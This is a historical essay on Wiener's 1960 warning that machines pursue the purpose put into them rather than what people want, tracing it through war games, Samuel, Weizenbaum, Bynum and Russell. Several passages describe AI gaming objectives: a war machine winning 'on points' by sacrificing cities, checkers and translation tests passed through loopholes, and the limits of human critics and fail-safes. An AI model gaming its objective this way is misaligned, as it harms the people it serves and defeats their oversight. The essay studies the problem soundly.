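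Jacobs's story doesn't fit this reading perfectly. Arbesman, who discussed the book in his newsletter, writes that the holy man made the paw to show that people who interfere with fate do so to their sorrow. Wiener mentioned this purpose too, but his interpretation doesn't account for it. A talisman made to punish its owners is not simply literal-minded. If it were indifferent to the son, it could have produced the money in many ways, most of which would have left him alive. Literal-mindedness explains why nothing protected the son's life, but in the story he died because the paw was made to teach the holy man's lesson. With a machine, there would have to be some other reason why whatever was left out of the goal stands in the way of achieving it. In war there is such a reason, because a country that wants to destroy more of its enemy usually has to risk more of itself.

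Wiener's book moves quickly from the news of the death to the second wish, as if the parents made it in the first shock. In the original story, about a week passes, so the father had time to think and still made a wish he had to reverse.

The third tale comes from the *Arabian Nights*. A fisherman hauls up a jar bearing the seal of Solomon and lets out a genie. Early in its imprisonment the genie had meant to reward whoever freed it, but over the ages it decided to kill him instead. The fisherman flatters the genie into showing how such a great being could fit into such a small jar, closes the lid, and throws the jar back into the sea.

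In the tale of the fisherman and the genie, the danger is a hostile agent. The fisherman makes no wish, so more careful wording could not have prevented the trouble. He could have avoided it only by leaving the jar shut, and he survives because the genie is easy to fool. The genie's intentions had also changed while it was in the jar, so even an accurate account of its early intentions would have misled him.

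This makes it odd that Wiener said the point of all three stories was the literal-mindedness of magic, because the genie isn't literal-minded. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he had used the genie for machines that learn and the monkey's paw for machines that cannot. By 1961 he had changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, and expected learning machines to be literal-minded as well. Samuel's program gives the later view some support, because learning changed its weights but never its instruction to gain pieces. A machine can find inventive ways to win and still have no standard of success except the one its makers supplied. Wiener's argument about nuclear war depends on this kind of machine, and the genie plays little part in it.

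### Learning from a war that nobody has fought

In the 1960 essay Wiener thought it "quite in the cards" that people would use learning machines to program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. Samuel's program had learned checkers by playing it, and losing a game did no harm. A machine could not learn nuclear war this way, because by the time it had experienced enough real wars, there would probably be no human beings left. The weapons would also have changed so much that the early lessons no longer applied.

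The builders would therefore have to train the machine on war games, as armies train their officers. Caffrey, a lieutenant colonel who reviewed the history of wargaming, writes that armies have used war games for centuries for the same reason student doctors now practise on simulated patients, because real mistakes do too much harm.

A war game needs a rule for deciding who has won. An officer knows that the rule stands for something else, and in a real war he can ask whether a move that would win the game would also help his country, but the machine has only the rule. Wiener warned that if the rule doesn't match the country's real aims, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything people care about, including national survival.

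A fixed program is easier to inspect, but an army that expects a clever enemy has a reason to prefer a learning machine, because an opponent who finds a trick that works against fixed rules can keep using it. The chapter in *Cybernetics* suggests this reason in its account of a fight between a mongoose and a cobra. The snake makes each strike separately, while the mongoose feints and dodges, feinting earlier and earlier until it catches the snake at full stretch and bites through its brain. Wiener thought the mongoose won because it used more of the history of the fight. He had seen one such fight and films of others, and he did not guarantee that he had interpreted them correctly.

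In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener wrote that a machine can learn to perform any task, provided there is a clear and objective test of success. Checkers has such a test, since even a child can tell who has won. Without one, the task is like the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the hedgehogs used as balls unroll themselves and the Queen keeps changing the rules. Nobody can learn how to win that game, because winning has no meaning in it.

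Real wars are somewhere in between. The two sides can agree on who holds a city and still disagree about whether taking it was worth the losses. To train a machine, its builders have to replace such disagreements with a formula, which may leave out something important. They still need one, because without it the machine would have nothing to learn from.

Wiener stated this conclusion most strictly in 1961, when he wrote that the game must define winning by the same values people hold when a real war ends. He added that people can persuade themselves to call destruction victory, but that nobody should expect a machine to do the same. He warned that "we shall find the ghost knocking at our door" if we ask for victory without knowing what we mean by it.

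In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener warned that a machine playing a war game for victory will pursue it even if that exterminates its own side, unless the definition of victory explicitly includes survival. He expected many people who programmed such a game to leave out that condition, like the father in W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", who wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

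Wiener gave the shortest version of his warning in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report dated 24 February 1964. He said that if you have a formal criterion for winning a war, you had better be sure it is what you really want and "not a formalization of what you want". Otherwise the computer may technically win the war and destroy everything.

Nobody could follow this advice literally, because any criterion that a computer can use is a formalization. Wiener was more careful in 1960, when he warned against a "colorful imitation" of the real purpose. A formula can be good enough if it ranks the available outcomes as people would. Still, the interview shows that the task is hard because people would have to translate their wishes into a formula and then check it against wishes they may never have put into words.

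Wiener did not always separate this difficulty from a second one. A war game contains assumptions about the effects of the bombs as well as a definition of victory, and its builders might define victory perfectly and still get those effects wrong. Wiener repeated the saying that good generals fight the last war and bad ones the war before that, since the rules of the game never catch up with the facts. Earlier generations at least had veterans whose experience was not too far out of date, but he wrote that there were no experts on a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. People could only guess at the destruction, hunger, disease and demoralisation it would cause.

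Wiener thought the conjectures would be biased. The people who predicted the least damage could present themselves as patriots. If nuclear war was pointless, the armed forces had lost much of their purpose, and the missile companies would lose an ideal market, since customers can use each missile only once. Wiener was describing incentives, and he offered no evidence that anyone had distorted an estimate. But if he was right, the errors in a war game would tend to make war look more survivable than it would be.

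### A war game in numbers

Wiener gave no figures, so the following game is invented. A machine can follow policy A, follow policy B, or not fight. Under policy A, it destroys 90 enemy bases and its own side loses 60 cities. Under policy B, it destroys 20 bases and its own side loses no cities. The table gives the score of each choice under three definitions of victory.

| Choice | Enemy bases destroyed | Own cities lost | 1 point per base | Also −2 per city | Also −50 for going to war |
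|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90 | 60 | 90 | −30 | −80 |
| Policy B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | −30 |
| No war | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the designers start by awarding one point per base destroyed. Policy A then wins by 90 points to 20. Cities don't affect the score, and the machine loses 60 of them because the policy that destroys the most bases also provokes the most retaliation.

The designers notice this and subtract two points for each city lost. Policy A falls to 90 − 120 = −30, and policy B becomes the best choice. With a penalty of w points per city, A scores 90 − 60w and beats B only when w is below about 1.17. But policy B still scores 20 and staying at peace scores 0, so the machine will start a war whenever it can destroy a few bases without losing a city. A larger penalty would not change this, since policy B loses no cities. The designers may think they have fixed the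 problem because the machine now protects every city.

The designers can subtract 50 points for going to war, which makes peace the best of the three choices. This works until somebody invents a policy that destroys 60 bases without losing a city. That policy scores 60 − 50 = 10, and the machine goes to war again. If the enemy has already attacked, peace is no longer available, and subtracting 50 points from every remaining choice doesn't change which one is best. Each correction fixes only the case the designers had in mind.

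All of this assumes that the game is accurate. Suppose that policy B would really lose 15 cities, because the enemy has submarines that the game leaves out. At two points a city, its true score is 20 − 30 = −10, worse than peace. The machine could not learn this from the game, however many times it played, because the game would always record no losses.

An actual war game would involve many more choices and a great deal of chance, so the designers could not check every policy in a table, as one can here. The machine's supposed advantage is that it finds policies they have not thought of.

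### What the military was doing

Wiener said in 1960 that non-learning automata were "probably already in use" in push-button war. He named no system, but the United States was then building a very large one for air defence.

In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive debris east of Kamchatka, and tests showed that only an atomic explosion could explain it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory presents this as the new threat behind SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), the air-defence system for which the laboratory was founded. The laboratory belonged to Wiener's university. IBM, where Samuel worked, developed and manufactured the hardware for SAGE, which it describes as the world's largest computer project at the time.

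SAGE linked 23 sites in the United States and Canada. It processed radar and weather reports and coordinated weapons, but people still worked at its consoles. An operator could request information about an object on the screen and use a light gun to assign an identification number to an aircraft. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* adds that the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles by the time the system was fully operational in 1963. SAGE is a fair example of Wiener's saying about generals and the last war, but not of a machine that decides for itself when to start a war.

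His other worry, the war game, had a close counterpart at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) uses RAND's archives to compare two games from the mid-1950s. RAND's mathematicians built the first, and its social scientists built the second in protest. Each division called its game the Cold War Game.

Like Wiener, the mathematician Olaf Helmer started from the fact that nobody could experiment by dropping bombs on armies and factories. He argued that a war game had to substitute for experiment. More hopeful than Wiener, he concluded that if the players imitated other countries closely enough, the outcome should predict the consequences of an American strategy. He thought of the human player as something like an analogue computer that receives stimuli and produces decisions, and he believed that judgment belonged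 in designing the game, not in playing it.

The players managed nineteen countries with simple economies of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, sabotage one another and go to war. In one game the United States and the Soviet Union used hydrogen bombs in their first moves, and a third player, representing an artificial Middle East, then occupied both. The final round also ended in atomic war, after about two years of game time.

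*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* argues that the game was too abstract to engage the players' moral intuitions, though it concedes that nobody can be certain why they acted as they did. But the mathematicians' table of losses suggests a simpler explanation. A hydrogen-bomb attack destroyed 50 per cent of the target's capital and 30 per cent of its population if the attacker had suffered no attack that year and the target none the year before. In other circumstances, the losses were 30 and 15 per cent. A more severe level took 60 and 40 per cent in all cases. If a country suffered several attacks in one year, the players counted only the worst.

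Anyone who studied these rules would see that striking first could be an advantage, and that a second attack of equal size in the same year did no further damage. If the players were using this table when they opened with hydrogen bombs, they may just have been playing well. A learning machine would have found the same openings, and it would have had no reason to check whether a second hydrogen bomb really does no further damage.

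The social scientists thought that the mathematicians still relied on judgment but hid it in their numbers. Their own game relied on the players' knowledge of history, politics and culture, and it never went nuclear. One of them, W. P. Davison, recalled that players felt a crushing responsibility. People who had called for bold policies in the classroom or in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

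The two games had different rules and different players, so comparing them cannot show that realism produced the restraint. The social scientists may already have been more cautious people. Davison's report is somewhat better evidence, because he described the same people behaving differently inside and outside the game. In any case, the restraint came from the players' own horror of nuclear war, which no rule required. A machine trained on the same realistic game would not gain that restraint unless its score included whatever had frightened the human players.

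The mathematicians' game produced no definite scientific results, and RAND moved towards games that used computers. In 1954 Alexander Mood, who had helped to develop the mathematicians' game, already expected a computer to make "a host of minor decisions" in a game, following general instructions from the players. This would delegate some decisions to a machine, but far less than letting a learning machine choose when to launch.

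Wiener offered only surmise for that step. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or Russia, or both, were toying with the idea. U.S. News & World Report quotes him as having "no doubt" that people were considering the big button from the learning-machine point of view, because such ideas were current. He also claimed that people were trying to program computers for nuclear war by artificial criteria of success, which he called "top-level foolishness", but he did not identify them. He had publicly refused to help with missile work in 1947, so he was not well placed to know about secret projects. SAGE and the RAND games confirm that the military was automating parts of its work and that serious people hoped to test strategies in games whose rules they had made up, but they do not support his claims about learning machines.

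### People who want a machine to decide

A machine can launch missiles only if somebody gives it that power. Wiener devoted several pages of the book to the kind of person who would, whom he called a gadget worshiper. The gadget worshiper is an engineer, or an organiser of engineers, who is impatient with people because they are undependable and unpredictable. He picks meek subordinates who carry out his ideas and have few of their own. He is delighted to learn that a machine can do their work, because it is fast, never talks back and needs no consideration. Wiener found such people under both capitalism and communism.

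He suspected a further motive, though he admitted it was hard to establish in any particular case. People who face a terrible decision want to put the responsibility somewhere else. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat first. An officer issues some blank cartridges to a firing squad, so that no soldier can be sure he fired a fatal shot. Adolf Eichmann's defence at his trial also placed the responsibility elsewhere. Wiener thought the official who pushes the button in the "next (and last) atomic war" would ease his conscience in this way. A computer suits this purpose especially well, because the official cannot fully understand it and can presume that it is objective.

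This gives the company in *The Monkey's Paw* a more important role than Wiener did. The father made a careless wish, but the factory's owners ran the machinery that killed his son, and they paid £200 without admitting responsibility.

Because the book was about religion, Wiener described the abuse of automation as a sin. He applied the words "sorcery" and "simony" to people who use automation merely for personal profit or to unleash nuclear war. Simony is the buying and selling of church offices and the supernatural powers attached to them. Wiener considered curiosity about automata legitimate, and the sin lay in using great powers for base purposes. He had made the same complaint in the missile letter of 1947. It has little to do with literal-minded machines, since a sorcerer in this sense may know exactly what he wants and get it.

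In the interview he put more weight on laziness. Asked whether computers might get the upper hand over people, he said there was definitely a danger, but an intellectual one. He said that if people were no smarter than their machines, the result would be suicide, not assassination. He estimated, evidently as a guess, that people used computers intelligently in 10 per cent of cases, and said that buyers often wanted the machine to supply "intelligence that isn't there".

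The same article quotes Robert Fano, who directed Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT. Fano compared a computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but which nobody would think of banning. Wiener agreed that the fault lay with people. But the comparison suits the sorcerer better than the father in Jacobs's story. The father meant no harm and was not irresponsible in any ordinary sense, but his wish was granted in a way he failed to foresee, which cannot happen with a knife.

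Fano also thought that nobody could stop the technology, only channel it, like a river. Wiener accepted that the knowledge was irreversible, and compared it to the fruit that Adam and Eve ate. Still, he insisted that people had held back advances before and didn't have to use a new weapon as soon as they had made it. He now said that in particular situations it might be wiser not to use the machines at all.

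### Fail-safe devices and the human critic

Wiener wanted people who do use such machines to stay involved while the machines run. He wrote that we usually get what we want because the feedback passes through us and we can turn back before it is too late. If engineers build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it finishes, a badly chosen goal becomes much more dangerous. He said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over when he saw a tree ahead.

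Wiener thought automation would require more thinking from people, although gadget worshipers expected it to save them the trouble. The designer of an automatic system has to foresee every stage before the system starts, whereas a person who does the job himself can look a short way ahead and deal with difficulties as they arise.

One popular answer in 1964 was the "fail-safe" device, which makes a machine fail harmlessly. A pump about to break down, for example, should empty itself of water rather than explode. Wiener considered this a legitimate technique against a danger that engineers already understand, but of very little use against one that nobody has recognised. He thought a remote danger to the survival of the human race might well go unrecognised, since such dangers "do not bear a label on their face".

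In the invented war game, every part of the machine is working when it chooses policy A for its score of 90. The fault is in the definition of victory, so a device that blocks the launch when a wire breaks or a signal is lost would not operate.

This counts against some safety devices more than others. The handle in the car protects the driver from any obstacle he can see, including ones the engineers never imagined, and a rule against launching any missile without a person's consent would be similarly general. But such a safeguard relies on the person to recognise the danger, and an official who sees only the machine's score may well consent. Wiener concluded that fail-safe devices may be necessary but that nobody should consider them sufficient.

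He also argued that poorly defined goals had done little harm in the past because people lacked the technical power to pursue them very far. His example was medicine. When doctors could do little and many infants died, it made sense to fight death in every case. At a dinner, Wiener heard a group of doctors, including a Nobel laureate, discuss treating old age as a disease and postponing death indefinitely. The prospect terrified him. If it succeeded for everyone, he argued, humanity could not long survive, and doctors would have to choose whose life to end or stop prolonging. One can doubt the demographic prediction and still accept the general point that prolonging life had seemed a complete statement of the doctor's purpose only because doctors could not fully achieve it.

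For tasks without a reliable formula, Wiener proposed keeping a human critic. His main example was translation, which both sides in the Cold War wanted to automate so that they could read what the other was saying. A learning machine would need a test of a good translation, and linguists had no rules that could supply one. He considered having one machine translate an English text into Danish and another translate it back. A person who knows English would then check whether the result was recognisably equivalent to the original.

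He called this test necessary but not sufficient. If both machines leave the text in English, the final version matches the original perfectly, even though nothing has been translated into Danish. Samuel had found a similar loophole in his checkers program, which could have made its successive scores agree by counting the squares on the board.

Wiener therefore wanted an expert translator to teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher does. Perhaps the machine would eventually learn enough to need only an occasional refresher course. The translator could also help while a text was being translated, by choosing among several grammatical versions of each sentence the one that best fitted the sense. The translator would handle more work, and the machine would not need a complete formula for good translation because a person would supply the missing judgment.

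Wiener thought the same applied at least as strongly to medical diagnosis. A machine might pick out signs for the doctor to consider, but it did not need to complete the diagnosis alone. He warned that a machine with a closed and permanent policy would sooner or later cause much illness and many deaths. One round of careful design was not enough, because circumstances change and people have to keep reconsidering the division of work between man and machine. He made the same argument about societies, telling readers in both Moscow and America that rigid doctrines were dangerous whatever they contained.

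A human critic is a more practical safeguard than certainty about the purpose, because a translator can reject a bad sentence without being able to define a good one. But a critic has to be able to recognise mistakes, so the proposal fails for nuclear war, the case that worried Wiener most. He ended his discussion of critics by reminding his readers that "in the game of atomic warfare, there are no experts". Nobody has seen enough nuclear wars to correct a machine's mistakes the way a translator can.

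In the interview he suggested a more modest use for computers in war. Some people wanted systems to tell them when to push the button, but he wanted systems to show them what would happen if they pushed it in many different circumstances and, above all, when not to push it. Such a system would depend on the same conjectures as the war game, so it might still predict that policy B would lose no cities when it would really lose 15. But it would at least show the official that policy A would lose 60 cities, whereas the launching machine would have acted on a score of 90. The official would need enough time before the missiles arrived to read the forecast and question it.

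## Samuel's refutation and the essay's readers before 2012

Wiener's 1960 essay is now known mainly for its sentence about the purpose put into the machine, but its early readers mostly argued about other parts. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had supplied Wiener's main evidence, read the essay as a claim that machines can have a will of their own. In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum used it to warn about programs that nobody understands. The philosopher Terrell Bynum later presented Wiener as the founder of computer ethics in a paper that doesn't include the essay in its references.

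### "A machine is not a genie"

Science published Samuel's reply on 16 September 1960, four months after the essay. In the passages that Today in Science History quotes, he defended the saying Wiener had rejected, that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in. Pessimists Archive quotes the same sentence with the words "Wiener to the contrary" in the middle. His argument runs roughly as follows:

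1. Unless it malfunctions, a machine does only what its instructions make it do.
2. A person supplies those instructions, including any rules by which the machine changes its own behaviour.
3. So whatever the machine seems to intend is either what the programmer specified in advance, or a "subsidiary" intention that follows from it by the programmer's rules.
4. The machine therefore has no will of its own.

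Samuel added that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel's argument is a good reply to Wiener's comparison with slavery if Wiener meant that a machine, like the enslaved Greek philosopher, has wishes of its own. A machine whose intentions all come from a programmer has no reason of its own to rebel.

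None of the four steps, however, rules out a mistaken purpose. In Wiener's bottle factory, somebody specified maximum productivity in advance, and running the line while the warehouse fills up is a subsidiary intention that follows from that goal. The owner goes bankrupt even though the machine has no will and does only what follows from what people put into it. Wiener himself assumes something like Samuel's view, since his sentence concerns a purpose that people put into the machine.

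Samuel wrote of the programmer's intentions "as specified in advance", which treats what a programmer specifies and what he wants as the same thing. They match only if he specifies well. Samuel had reason to know this, because with one sign reversed, his own program would have learned to lose its pieces, and every move would still have followed from his instructions.

Samuel's word "derived" also needs care, because a student can accept the axioms of geometry and still be surprised by a theorem derived from them. In the invented war game of the previous section, nobody told the machine to lose 60 cities, but the loss followed from the designers' scoring rule and the facts of the game. Even if Samuel is right about where the machine's policy came from, that gives the designers no reason to expect that they will like it.

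Samuel's complaint about magic mostly misses the point of Wiener's magical examples. His account fits the sorcerer's broom, which fetches water only because the apprentice told it to, though not the genie in the jar, which has a will. Wiener had also invited the attack by rejecting the old saying outright, when he needed only the more modest claim that designers cannot always foresee the results of their instructions.

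The choice Samuel offered between magic and a mechanical view of man would not have troubled everyone in his field. Burck's Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) reported that the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon considered man no more and no less determinate than the computer. In their view, a man's genes program him at birth, and his talents then depend on how he uses what life supplies. Someone who thinks this can agree with Samuel that machines are mechanical and still see no important difference between them and people.

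### Will the computer outwit man?

Wiener's lecture had meanwhile made headlines. Freethink describes press coverage that presented him as a new, better-educated Samuel Butler, with Arthur Samuel of IBM as his opponent. Freethink is polemical and interested in old scares that came to nothing, so it may have picked the most alarming clippings. Still, Butler's story is easy for a newspaper to tell, and it is about machines taking over, whereas Wiener warned about machines that do what their owners asked.

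Burck's article shows how the wider debate stood in October 1964, some months after Wiener's death. It opens with the sorcerer's apprentice but never names Wiener. Burck sorted the public's fears into three kinds, all of which Wiener had written about: mass unemployment, machines intelligent enough to reduce people to an inferior role, and people giving up important decisions because a computer makes them so neatly.

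Burck relied largely on Samuel for his view of whether machines could be superior to people. Samuel's checkers program now beat him consistently, but he insisted that it used no information or technique beyond human reach. He said it won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He meant this to be reassuring, but it is nearly Wiener's argument that human criticism of machines may come too late.

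Samuel had a better answer to the worry about understanding. He expected programs to modify their own rules, modify how they modified them, and even design more powerful machines. But a machine could do none of this until somebody had shown it how, and he thought that showing it would take a higher order of understanding than the intelligence it was to imitate. People's control over machines would therefore grow with their ability to build them. If Samuel was right, people would meet Wiener's demand that understanding keep pace with performance in the course of building more capable machines.

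Samuel's program is a poor example of this, since he wrote its learning procedure and still could not predict its weights. Someone deciding whether to stop a learning machine halfway through a task needs to know what it has learned, and may not be able to work that out even from a thorough knowledge of the learning procedure.

Samuel allowed one apparent exception. People might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. He guessed that the chance of building a reasonable copy was about the same as the chance of every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck supported him by estimating that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents for each brain cell and 1 cent for each connection. But Burck also estimated that the brain has roughly 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each. At those prices, the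 cells would cost $500 million and the connections $10 billion. The $1 quintillion estimate is about right only if every cell connects to every other.

### What we want from the machines

In the article, David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, come closest to Wiener's sentence. They had warned in Science about letting computers treat special problems as routine calculations. For example, a computer might plot the route of a new highway from physical factors alone, without accounting for how ugly the result would be. They worried that a neat answer tempts people to skip value judgments and escape responsibility. Burck also reports a concern that military systems would react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to make any judgment.

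Johnson and Kobler concluded that people should not let mechanised decision systems act on human affairs without "realistic human processing" until they could "determine more perfectly what we want from the machines". This covers much of what Wiener had argued in 1960, including the problem of speed, but the remedy is different. Wiener asked for certainty about the machine's purpose, whereas Johnson and Kobler wanted to keep people in the process until the purpose was clearer.

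The psychologist Ulric Neisser explained why a machine would leave things out. He argued that people act from several motives together, including when they believe they have only one aim in mind, whereas a computer works only on the problem somebody has assigned it. This does little harm in technical work, where the test of success is fairly simple. But in business, government or war, people judge a decision by standards as subtle as human thinking, and they expect a human decision maker to do the right thing even in circumstances nobody anticipated.

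Neisser's explanation doesn't require the machine to have a will, so Samuel's refutation doesn't apply to it. One researcher whom Burck quoted thought nobody would want to copy all of man's motives. In Burck's summary of this view, the machine's great merit was its single-mindedness. That is probably true when the problem is well chosen.

Burck agreed that the warnings had a valid point but found them one-sided. He argued that they were based on supposition rather than experience, and that they assumed people would take the worst possible course. Military and computer experts, he noted, were already studying the problem of speed. He also argued that programming a computer forces people to formulate their problems more thoroughly than they ever have, and that a company that handed its judgment to a machine would soon lose to smarter competitors.

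The argument from competition is sound within limits. Competition works by ruining the firms that get things wrong, such as Wiener's bottle manufacturer. An industry can survive that because other firms remain to supply the bottles, but a nuclear war leaves no comparable replacements. Programming makes people state their goals, and some will notice an omission when they see the goal written down. But stating a goal clearly isn't always enough, since the father in *The Monkey's Paw* did so and it didn't help him.

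### Weizenbaum and programs nobody understands

Weizenbaum, who like Wiener worked at MIT, began his Science article *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) by mocking the typical balanced essay on the subject. Such an essay lists the good things computers have done, often claiming that the social order would have collapsed without them, and then mentions certain problems.

Weizenbaum took the argument about comprehension from Wiener. He thought that large computer systems had already exceeded people's understanding, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he called such programs incomprehensible. *What computers shouldn't do*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, summarises his conclusion as a list of decisions that people should not give to computers, including law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning. The notes illustrate the problem with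 IBM's later chess computer, Deep Blue. You may know how Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move against the world champion Garry Kasparov.

Weizenbaum's position is stronger than Wiener's. Wiener worried only that people might understand a machine too late, so a slower machine could in theory have satisfied him. Slowing the machine down doesn't help if the program is too large for any one person to follow, or if the people who wrote its parts have left and nobody can reconstruct what they had in mind.

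Weizenbaum also had objections that would remain even if everybody understood the program and its purpose was exactly right. *The Limits of Computation* explains that he wanted a limit on what people ought to ask of computers, not only on what computers can do. He worried about programs that simulated sympathy or respect while following an instrumental logic. Suppose a computer therapist is built to make its patients better, and it does. Wiener's sentence gives no reason to object, because the purpose put into the machine is the one people desired. Weizenbaum would still say that the patients had taken part in a deception, and that people who get used to such encounters come to think of themselves as mechanisms.

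*The Limits of Computation* notes that Weizenbaum also foresaw how hard it would be to contest a computer's decision. This is related to Wiener's worry about intervention, but it concerns decisions that have already been made. A person appealing against a judge's decision can attack the judge's reasons. If the decision came from a program nobody can follow, there may be no stated reason to attack, and the official who used it can answer that he only read out the result. Wiener had expected officials to use computers in this way to ease their consciences. Weizenbaum's argument adds how this would affect the people subject to the decisions.

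### Samuel's second reply

Two decades after Samuel's refutation, the mathematician P. R. Masani sent him a 1952 paper by Wiener to comment on for Wiener's collected works. Samuel wrote several drafts of his comments, which he gave the same title as the paper, *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981). He told Masani that he had found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review while disagreeing with Wiener as much as he did.

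Samuel called the 1952 paper level-headed and mentioned the 1960 essay mainly as a contrast. He wrote that Wiener had in later years developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and found it ironic that Wiener did not live to see that his fears were largely unjustified. In a loose passage among the drafts, Samuel wrote that people who shared Wiener's view did science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings".

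This is an odd charge to bring against Wiener, who had said for years that the danger came from what people did with the machine. Samuel quoted the 1952 paper as stating that machines threaten humanity only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and he judged this conclusion still valid. A badly chosen goal is such a shortcoming, so Samuel accepted the premise behind the 1960 sentence while dismissing the essay that contained it. And if a machine is carrying out a stupid instruction too quickly for anyone to stop it, blaming the person who gave the instruction doesn't make the machine any safer.

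Samuel's criticism of Wiener's predictions was stronger. He wrote that Wiener, like most people in the early 1950s, had expected automatic factories too soon because nobody appreciated how much even menial factory work depends on vision. Wiener had also doubted that machines would soon translate languages or do the work of file clerks and librarians without human help, but by 1981 storing and processing information was the computer's main use.

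A record of mistaken forecasts is weak evidence against a warning that applies only to machines people cannot correct. The successes Samuel had in mind were mostly in handling information, where a clerk who finds a wrong entry can usually correct it. Samuel may have had some doubt himself, since in another draft passage he feared that recent advances, especially chips with enormous numbers of components, would have greatly increased Wiener's obsession.

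### Wiener as a founder of computer ethics

Computer ethicists received Wiener much more warmly. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Bynum credits him with founding information ethics, which deals with every means of storing, sending and processing information, from the telephone to human memory. Bynum describes him mostly as a moral philosopher of the good life, who held that human beings flourish by learning, reasoning and adapting. In this account, justice requires the freedom to develop one's possibilities, equality between persons, unlimited good will, and no more compulsion by the state than the community needs. Wiener stated these principles in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, and Bynum named them.

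Bynum also described Wiener's worries about automatic factories, his meetings with union leaders and managers to plan for them, and his help in designing a glove that would let deaf people feel speech. Bynum discussed the danger of machines with goals of their own, or with bad goals from their owners, in only part of one section near the end. There he drew on a 1959 magazine interview in which Wiener gave examples of existing decision-making machines, including a war-games machine that the US government used to teach military planning and tactics. Teaching officers is far from deciding when to launch, but this machine is firmer evidence than the surmise Wiener offered in 1964.

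The section comes close to the value alignment problem. Bynum quoted Wiener's 1954 warning about the literal-minded machine and inferred that decision-making machines seem to need something like a code of ethics in their programs. He added that a machine that can learn might alter that code. The inference about a code of ethics is more Bynum's than Wiener's. Wiener had asked people to inspect a machine's principles and refuse the machine if they found them unacceptable. Writing acceptable principles into the machine is a further task, and it would require someone to decide what the code should contain.

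Bynum also wrote that Wiener ruled out ever trusting machines to make critical decisions in place of people. The two passages Bynum quoted are less absolute. In one, Wiener wrote that nobody should transfer such a choice to a machine without continuing to accept full responsibility for it, and in the other he made an exception for a machine whose laws people have examined and found acceptable.

Because Bynum worked from the books and the interview, his account includes the literal-minded machine but omits the condition Wiener added in 1960, that people may be too slow to correct it. The omission fits the problems his field mostly dealt with. Bynum singled out the work of the philosopher James Moor, who argued in 1985 that computers let people do things they never could before and so create "policy vacuums", which people must fill with new rules. Bynum's examples were students who paste together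 term papers from the web and children who can reach pornography on the family computer. Teachers and parents notice such problems after they have begun and then scramble to write rules for them.

In a 1991 keynote address to a conference on computing and human values, Bynum said that philosophers could argue endlessly about the meaning of privacy or fairness, but that people could act to advance such values without absolute clarity or unanimity about them. That is sensible advice when a decision can be revised, as when a school rewrites its plagiarism policy the next term. Wiener demanded much more certainty because he was thinking of machines that would leave no time to try again.

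## Stuart Russell, King Midas and the value alignment problem

Computer ethicists drew mostly on Wiener's books. In the early 2010s, people who worried about future AI systems went back to the 1960 essay and found much of it familiar. One of them posted extracts on a forum that regularly discussed such worries. The extracts included the war game that a machine wins on points, the remark that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and Wiener's full sentence about the purpose put into the machine. The post presented them alongside the forum's own themes, such as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an ordinary wish leaves a great deal unsaid.

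Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, did the most to bring the sentence to AI researchers in general. He and Peter Norvig wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which more than 1,300 universities use, according to the author's note in Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell recalls there that the textbook's first edition, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" that reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 he thought that question was possibly the most important one facing humanity. That November he tried out his ideas on a mostly retired audience at an art gallery in south London.

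### From an online comment to the textbook

A year later Russell (2014) contributed a comment, *Of myths and moonshine*, to a debate on Edge, a website where scientists discuss large questions. He does not mention Wiener, but he makes Wiener's point about magic in mathematical form. If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables. Russell called this the old story of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice or King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

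An invented example shows where the extreme values come from. A program that irrigates a farm to maximize the harvest can draw up to 100 units of water from a reservoir that also supplies a village. The hundredth unit helps the crop far less than the first, but as long as it helps at all, the program takes it and the village gets none. If the objective also gave some weight to the village's supply, the program would stop when another unit was worth more to the village than to the crop. Russell's "often" is needed because a village with its own well would not be harmed.

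Russell's account fills a gap in Wiener's use of *The Monkey's Paw*. The paw killed the son because a holy man had made it to teach people a lesson, and a machine has no such motive. In Russell's account, nobody has to intend the harm, because the machine uses up whatever its objective leaves out if doing so helps achieve that objective.

Russell concluded that AI research should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He compared alignment to containment in nuclear fusion research, meaning that it should be a normal part of the work. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, reprinted this passage.

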